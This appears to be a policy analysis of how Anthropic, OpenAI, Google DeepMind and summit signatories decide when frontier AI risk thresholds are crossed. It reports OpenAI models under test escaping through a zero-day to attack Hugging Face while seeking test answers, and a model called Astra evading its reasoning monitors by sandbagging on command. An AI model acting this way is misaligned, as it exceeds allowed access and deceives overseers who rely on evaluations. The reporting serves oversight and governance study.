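METR also had to work out how much of the speed-up was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

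In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments when each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they were trying far more of them. The reported speedup is close to the tenfold increase in labour that Cotra calculated a doubling might need. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and an emoji vote among enthusiastic users is a poor way to measure a speedup to within a factor of two or three.

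One reason to take METR's conclusion seriously is that its staff, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected substantial acceleration. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside commentator, had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone was surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying much the same thing in public.

Cotra went further than METR's study. On November 6, the day after it came out, she wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. METR had found that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, AI was probably most of the reason, and the policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report and was giving her own opinion, not METR's. She was writing about progress up to October, so she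 did not contradict the researchers who leaned against a crossing by July.

Her reading is reasonable, but it depends on the baseline. The policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. METR's baseline was the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and part of that period was relatively slow for Anthropic. If factors other than AI caused much of the speed-up in late 2025, the company may have reached a faster pace before AI was contributing much. If that pace was 1.5 times METR's baseline, the threshold would be 3 times METR's baseline, well above METR's estimate of 2. More data would not settle whether a few months of faster progress count as extended progress, because that depends on how the policy is worded.

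### What the redactions kept from readers

The terms of METR's work varied over time. In October it published a review of another section of the August report, on the risk that models with bad goals would cause harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review's publication and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. The reviewers had seen only the internal risk report, and they expected later work to have different terms.

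A company's power to veto reviews matters even when readers see no sign of its use, because they cannot see the reviews it has blocked. The November terms were better because they let Anthropic redact non-public information but gave it no veto. Yet readers saw all of the October review, but not most of the key evidence for the acceleration study. METR had seen far more for the study, so Anthropic had far more to redact.

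The missing evidence concerns nearly every part of the threshold. Readers can see the benchmark estimate, which helps them judge whether the pace has doubled. But Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, which readers would need to judge whether the trend will lead to greater acceleration. METR also could not share the forecasts for future models, and this was the most important omission because Anthropic soon based its determination on what it expected from such models.

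METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. The full version would have let other experts interpret the evidence for themselves, though it would not have settled the matter. METR conceded, in a passage quoted by Brinsa, that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

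Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a post on X. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". According to Brinsa, McCandlish conceded that the redactions made it harder for outsiders to verify METR's findings, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own research.

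This is a better argument than most companies have for secrecy. If the danger is that AI research is going too fast, publishing a guide to making it faster would add to the danger. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial position and shield its determination from criticism, and McCandlish is one of the two executives who make that determination. Showing the material to more people in confidence would avoid much of this conflict. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought a redacted report was better than none. He suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

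### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a company to file a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its first version on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10, and Zinner compared the three versions.

In the October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened to it before, and warned that it "may imminently meet" the automated research threshold. On November 10 it removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and replaced it with a determination that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall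 rate of ...". It said explicitly that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

A prospectus is an unusual place to announce this, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page as of November 12. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to hide bad news there. The threat of lawsuits also means companies tend to list every risk they can think of, and a lawyer might recommend declaring a threshold met when a safety team would still call it uncertain. No regulator checked the claim. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

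METR published its two reports on November 5, between the two amendments, but the dates alone do not establish that the reports caused the determination. Three days before METR published anything, Anthropic had warned that it might imminently meet the threshold, citing its own expectations and overall progress. But METR had been talking to Anthropic's staff since August, so the company may well have known what METR would conclude. The two groups could also have reached similar views independently from the same data.

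Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the day before the determination. In it, Anthropic found that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." METR had tested a version of the model and recorded its observations on September 23. METR considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's performance on a test that involved training a small language model quickly. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

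Anthropic's two statements can both be true, because a system card covers one model, while the pace of progress concerns a series of models and the people and machines that build them. The next model can arrive twice as soon even if no single model is remarkable. Still, someone who read only the system card on November 9 would have come away with nearly the opposite impression from someone who read the prospectus the next day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, headed his discussion of this part of the card "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2", using Anthropic's label for the risk. That is too harsh if he means that the finding was false, but Anthropic could have avoided the confusion by putting both conclusions in the same document. In the card, Anthropic promised only that more on "overall trends in acceleration" would follow soon.

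### What the disagreement was about

Anthropic and METR disagreed surprisingly little about the measurements. The private August report and METR's calculation from it both put the acceleration just under the threshold of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July, though both organisations considered a crossing plausible. The uncertainty in the estimate of 1.97 was many times larger than the 0.03 gap to the threshold, so the existing data could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

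They differed more over what to say about an estimate that close. Under the rule-out standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, a company that thinks it has plausibly crossed a threshold must act as if it has. The private sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of two would have been enough to require this in August. But by then Anthropic's policy required it only to discuss whether it believed a model had crossed the threshold. It could honestly say that it did not believe so while keeping serious doubts private.

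Anthropic based its November determination on what it expected to happen next, a ground that neither METR nor Cotra had argued. Cotra thought that progress up to October had already crossed the line, and Anthropic reached the same verdict four days later. There is a good case for using expectations, because a company that waits for proof will get its early warning late. In the prospectus, Anthropic described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators", which show a change only after it has happened. By the time a new model's benchmark scores confirm that research has sped up, the research that produced the model is over and work on its successor may be well under way.

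Expectations about future models are much harder to check than the acceleration in Anthropic's data, which METR could examine and recalculate. A forecast cannot be proved wrong until the date it refers to, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The policy's wording also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A company that expects AI to transform research eventually could have declared this threshold met years ago, so whether it is met depends on how soon and how confidently the company has to expect the doubling. Anthropic erred on the side of caution this time, but another company, or Anthropic under stronger competitive pressure, could use the same freedom to keep pushing back the date when it expects the doubling.

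### What the determination changed

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The policy lists the measures the company plans to take at this point, mostly for internal security and oversight. They include reaching a state Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", in which it would record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for threats from insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves." This responds to a risk that the prospectus also describes, that people may lose the ability to understand and control parts of the company's work as AI does more of it.

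Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models have acquired bad goals, including by examining their inner workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. It wants its own staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the combined participants in its established bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to do the same. On November 10, it told investors only that it was "evaluating the implications" of the determination and would report further.

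The determination probably did not make external review mandatory, since that rule covers models that have crossed the threshold and Anthropic had found none. This is a strange result, because Anthropic used forecasts that the public cannot see to declare that its research is speeding up enough to need stronger precautions, and it can still choose whether anyone outside the company reviews those forecasts.

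Anthropic's promise to delay development when it has a clear lead may have more force, because it also covers a model that the company "will soon have". A determination about expected models fits that wording much better than it fits the rule on external review, though Anthropic decides what counts as "soon".

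## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

The doubling that met Anthropic's threshold would fall well short of OpenAI's highest one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its top level for AI self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. In the framework's example, the new generation takes four weeks, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace and ten at double that pace. A lower level, for a model about as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer, calls only for tighter security.

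Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that makes progress "substantially" faster than its historical rate, but gives no number. The same speed-up could therefore cross the threshold at Anthropic, fall short of the top level at OpenAI and be a matter of opinion at Google DeepMind. Each company decides for itself whether its threshold has been crossed.

### OpenAI's leadership has the last word

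OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

Before releasing any covered model, OpenAI runs automated tests on it with pass marks set in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive" to gather more evidence. The pass marks guide the group but do not bind it, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

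The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair for one-year terms. It can also decide without the group, which under the framework has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. This gives the board a real check on the executives, but the check is internal to OpenAI, and nothing obliges the board to look at any particular case.

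OpenAI promises to work with third-party evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and if such testing is "available and feasible". It makes a similar promise about outside attempts to break a model's safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence. It has to consider what they write, but it decides how much weight to give it. As at Anthropic, outside scrutiny depends largely on what the company has already found, so if OpenAI's own tests miss something, it may never ask anyone else to look.

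Any employee can report a suspected breach of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the company commits to investigating. Outsiders have no equivalent process, though OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists outside reporting forms, regulators and the press among the ways the company might learn of a safety incident. OpenAI published that document in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. An outsider can therefore prompt an investigation of an incident, but cannot appeal a finding about what a model can do. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

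Neither document clearly assigns the burden of proof. The Preparedness Framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, which favours caution, but it also lets the Safety Advisory Group clear a model whose automated test results stayed below the pass marks, which is less cautious. According to the newer document, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". OpenAI applied this rule-out standard "out of an abundance of caution", and the document does not commit it to doing so again.

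### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can automate whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model was this capable.

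OpenAI called its decision precautionary, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted that the model "hits" High, as if the company had established that it did. OpenAI released the model with what it called its "most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date", which included automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities (Fortune, 2026).

The dispute was about which safeguards the High rating required. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework lists tighter security and protections against misuse. It also lists safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment". Within five days of the release, The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented the misalignment safeguards. The group argued that this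 also broke California's new AI safety law, SB 53.

OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this autonomy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it released with the model.

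The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. The framework's table of thresholds has one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, in a sentence about the danger that a skilled hacking model able to act alone could escape the monitoring OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. The safeguards column lists the misalignment protections without that condition.

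OpenAI's point is sensible, because a model that can't work alone for long is much less likely to cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. But the framework already covers this argument in an appendix, which lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims a company can use to satisfy the misalignment requirement and suggests tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. To make that claim, OpenAI has to establish that the model lacks autonomy, whereas under the reading it adopted in February, the requirement doesn't apply until the model has shown autonomy. OpenAI resolved its doubts about the model's hacking ability in favour of caution but did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

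The framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final word when it is unclear whether a model is covered. It names no one to settle other disputes about its meaning, so in practice OpenAI settled this one, in a report issued alongside the product that benefited. Every organisation has to interpret its own rules sometimes, and the drafters may well have meant what OpenAI said they meant. The clarification would have been more convincing if OpenAI had published it months earlier, before it had a model ready to ship. The Midas Project complained in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that developers both grade themselves and write the grading standards. In the Codex case, OpenAI also decided afterwards what its standards meant.

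Fortune covered the dispute again in July. Nolan (2026) gave both sides' positions in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* but reported no ruling by a court or regulator.

### Two tests of OpenAI's Critical threshold

Nolan's article was about a much more serious case, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable, unreleased one. They got out through a zero-day, a previously unknown security flaw, and were looking for the answers to the test they were taking.

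A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. The framework then requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

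Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it had met the definition. Tyler Johnson, the founder of The Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but said the flaws might not have been severe enough to cover "all severity levels". That doubt is fair for the first route to Critical, but the second route has no severity condition. Under the second route, OpenAI could still have argued that the attack was not new or that Hugging Face was not well defended.

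Johnson also pointed out that these models had reportedly worked alone for days, so OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy, as it had in February. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under the Safety and Security Committee's oversight, and would publish a technical report.

Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. In the same post, OpenAI confirmed that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

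Before it was sure whether Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. It planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, and to give third-party evaluators recommended security controls for the riskier tests. Evaluators now have to be able to contain the model as well as test it, which will probably limit how many organisations can do this work.

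OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that, as a precaution, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of publication. Its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used when running.

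OpenAI announced on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days while taking it. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

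This is a good way to handle an uncertain threshold. OpenAI took precautions when it could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed, kept testing, and 25 days later published its conclusion with enough evidence for outsiders to see the reasons for it. Anthropic had taken only the first step with Claude Opus 4, adding safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

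The halt is harder to assess. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, so the company never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. If "cannot rule out" had counted as a crossing, the framework would have required OpenAI to halt Astra's development in early August until it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI paused much of the work but continued some of it under tighter controls. No one outside the company had a say in whether the pauses achieved what the halt was for, though a supporter could argue that they did.

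OpenAI also had no published Critical standard to compare the safeguards with. It had written in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so by August 18, when Astra may already have reached that level. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the evidence was mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released the model on September 3, reported that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions. It also reported that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and that when told to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this evidence, but another judge might have weighed it differently.

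OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given that rating to the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. That model may have been less capable. OpenAI could have settled this by explaining which part of the definition the attack failed to meet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had asked for roughly this in July.

### Google DeepMind does not name who decides

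Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, added a lower set called Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. Before it first releases a new frontier model, the company runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to each level. It also sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach some time before a critical level.

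When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. If it decides the model is far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include updating the alert threshold. Sometimes this will be right, since an alert that goes off too early is not much use. But it also lets the company change a threshold after seeing that a model has reached it, and the framework names no one who must approve the change.

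The framework is just as vague about who makes the main decisions. Before the company releases a model that has reached one of the levels, an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable. This could be a committee, a department or a single executive. The three-sentence section on governance states that the company has clearly defined responsibilities but does not identify who holds them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes the new version as an improvement overall but calls this section "thin".

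The unnamed function does not judge a model's risk until the model has reached a level. The framework says only that "we" assess whether it has reached one. This earlier step matters more, because a model that reaches none of the levels automatically counts as an acceptable risk for both development and release.

Outside evidence is optional under Google DeepMind's framework. The company involves external experts "as needed", reviews external evaluations "as appropriate" and may engage governments "where appropriate". The framework doesn't specify how much weight an outside finding should get or give outsiders a way to contest a result. Once the company has itself determined that a model has reached a critical level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public, it aims to share information with the authorities.

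The company can also decide that no new determination is needed. An updated version of a released model needs a full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the company believes the difference could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. This avoids a lot of needless testing of minor updates, but it relies on the company to recognize significant ones.

The burden of proof varies by threshold. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth if the company "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it "provides sufficient uplift" to cause additional severe harm, but the framework does not specify what happens if the evidence is unclear.

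For its research thresholds, Google DeepMind may use information about how much AI is speeding up its own work. It reasons that no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into this than it does. That is sensible, and company records are probably the best evidence available. But an outsider can hardly examine them without the sort of access that Anthropic gave METR, which Google DeepMind's framework does not provide for.

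### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' safety practices. They drew up 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored every framework on every criterion and gave supporting quotations, reasons and suggested improvements for each score.

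Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are very low, but the standard came from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already achieved. A developer that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best of the twelve would score 75%, against a median of 20%. This was the most avoidable failure in the study, because a company can write down who makes a decision and who checks it without any new science, while nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI.

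Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The comparison below sets Meta, xAI and Microsoft against the three larger frameworks on that criterion, using the names and versions METR listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

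| Developer | Framework in December 2025 | Dedicated executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Similar role, described in detail (75%) |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Related role, mentioned without detail (25%) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | None credited |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | None credited |
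| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | None credited |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | None credited |

An executive risk officer is not an outside check, as Anthropic's example shows, but at least outsiders know whom to hold responsible.

Several frameworks also measure a model's risk against what competitors have released. Stelling and colleagues feared this could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind can accept a lower level of security than it recommends if other developers apply that level to similar models, and it does not attach OpenAI's conditions.

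The study scored documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. The scoring involved subjective judgment and assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Such scores can understate or overstate a company's safeguards. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were among the most thorough outside checks on any developer in 2026, yet Anthropic's policy did not require them. OpenAI's framework contained what looked like an unconditional promise of misalignment safeguards, but in February 2026 OpenAI read a condition into it that no one scoring the document in 2025 could have known about.

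Scores like these could also reward the wrong thing if companies face penalties for breaking their promises. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's law a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that promises to act "as appropriate" faces much less risk under such a law than one that makes a specific promise.

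Several of the policies have changed since the study. Anthropic has replaced its top-scoring policy with version 3. Google DeepMind has moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, according to its online version history. OpenAI has added its Frontier Governance Framework and, after Astra, promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations as its approach develops, but it has not committed to giving them any part in deciding whether a threshold has been crossed.

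## Summit commitments: Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2026

Many developers have a framework partly because they promised governments they would write one. At a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced together. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among them. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

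The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement about identifying thresholds for severe risk. The ministers hoped to agree on shared thresholds, whereas the companies had promised to set their own.

### What the companies promised

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to assess whether its models had breached them. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. In the extreme, a company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

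The company sets the thresholds, assesses whether a model has breached them, and judges whether its safeguards bring the remaining risk back below them. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times and qualifies most of the role given to outsiders. The company takes input on its thresholds from its home government (that of the country where it has its headquarters), considers the results of outside tests, and gives its home government details too sensitive to publish, all "as appropriate". It also assesses risks before and during training "as appropriate", but must always assess them before deployment.

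A note adds, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This is a good requirement, and a vague threshold like Google DeepMind's "substantially" faster progress arguably fails it. But the note does not specify who must be able to make the assessment, so a threshold that only the company's own staff can check might be enough.

Paragraph VIII requires each company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its models, judge whether its framework is adequate, and check that it follows the framework. A company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so, but the admission would be embarrassing, which is probably the purpose of the requirement.

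The companies also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly. This right seems to cover all eight paragraphs, including the promise to halt. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to keep its risks acceptable whatever its competitors did, and it published its reasons at length. One could argue that it broke the Seoul promise, which has no exception for competition, or that it used the flexibility every signatory had kept, and the commitments name nobody to decide which is right.

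### What the ministers promised

The ministers' statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), could have taken one of these decisions away from the companies. The ministers planned to work with industry, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without appropriate safeguards. Their two examples of what might pose such risks were a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

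With shared thresholds, a company could not change a threshold when one of its models got close, and a model that crossed it at one company would have crossed it at any other. But the ministers did not offer to decide when a particular model had crossed a threshold, and recognised only an "increasing role" for themselves in promoting credible outside evaluations. China did not join the statement, although Zhipu.ai had signed the companies' commitments the day before.

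The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that nations had "signed up to developing proposals", but the statement itself described having proposals ready before the French summit only as an "ambition".

Governments did not define thresholds that would require an international response at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. TVC News reported that the summit was supposed to do so but "went the other way". In their declaration, the countries only "note" the voluntary commitments from earlier summits. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Britain, which had hosted the first summit and co-chaired the second, refused to sign because it thought the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance". The thresholds that remained from Seoul were the companies' own.

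### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

A month later, on March 25, 2025, Google gave outsiders a reason to test the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. According to TIME, the card appeared 22 days later with only a brief section on safety. On April 28, Google added a 17-page document with specific results. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. Earlier that month, Fortune (2025) had asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google's statement did not address the question.

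On August 29, 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. According to press reports, 60 British parliamentarians signed it. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model.

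Google denied breaking its promises. In April its head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that a model card would follow at the production launch. In August a spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company as saying that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", the UK AI Security Institute. Google told TIME that three other testers were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It acknowledged that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release.

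The "experimental" defence is weak, because within days Google had offered the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users. But some of the letter's accusations are stronger than others. The commitments require a company to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had. They require it to consider outside results only as appropriate, so bringing in the British institute late broke no clear rule. A test before release would still have been much more useful. It is also unclear whether Britain counts as a home government here, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its parent company is American, and the British list of signatories names them together as "Google / Google DeepMind".

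The accusation under paragraph VIII is stronger. Google had promised to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved, but when journalists asked it directly, it did not give a proper answer until August. That delay is hard to reconcile with the promise. Google's best defence is that neither paragraph VIII nor the promise to report what models can do sets a deadline.

The parliamentarians could take their complaint only to the press. In July 2025 an MP had asked the British technology secretary for his assessment of Google's compliance over this model. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records the answer from Feryal Clark, a minister in the department: "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." Clark added that the AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers, and welcomed Google's latest one.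 She did not say whether Google had complied. Britain had helped to secure the commitments, but they gave it no power to rule on whether a company had kept them.

Other companies were open to the same criticism. In August 2025 TIME reported that xAI had yet to publish a safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. The article carried no reply from xAI. On the facts reported, this was a clearer failure than Google's, since Google had published something within a month. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, though it said it had tested the tool rigorously.

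Nolan recounts that OpenAI also declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The argument is reasonable, since the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models and OpenAI's reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But it means that a company decides both which of its models the commitments cover and whether it has kept them.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because the company was close by, but was also concerned about other apparent violations. He said "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation.

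### The Paris Call

By September 2026, some national leaders wanted more than voluntary commitments. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carries the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

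This comes closer to an international response than anything from Seoul, but it leaves out who would declare the threshold crossed. If states meet only after a developer announces a crossing, a developer could prevent the meeting by keeping quiet or by finding that its model falls just short.

The next attempt was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a summit that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on November 9, 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer included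 the Japanese company Sakana AI.

Only five of the original 16 Seoul companies appear on either list. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Google, Meta and China did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

In one passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. Read alone, this passage would move much of the judgment from companies to governments, but only where a national authority has set or recognised such standards.

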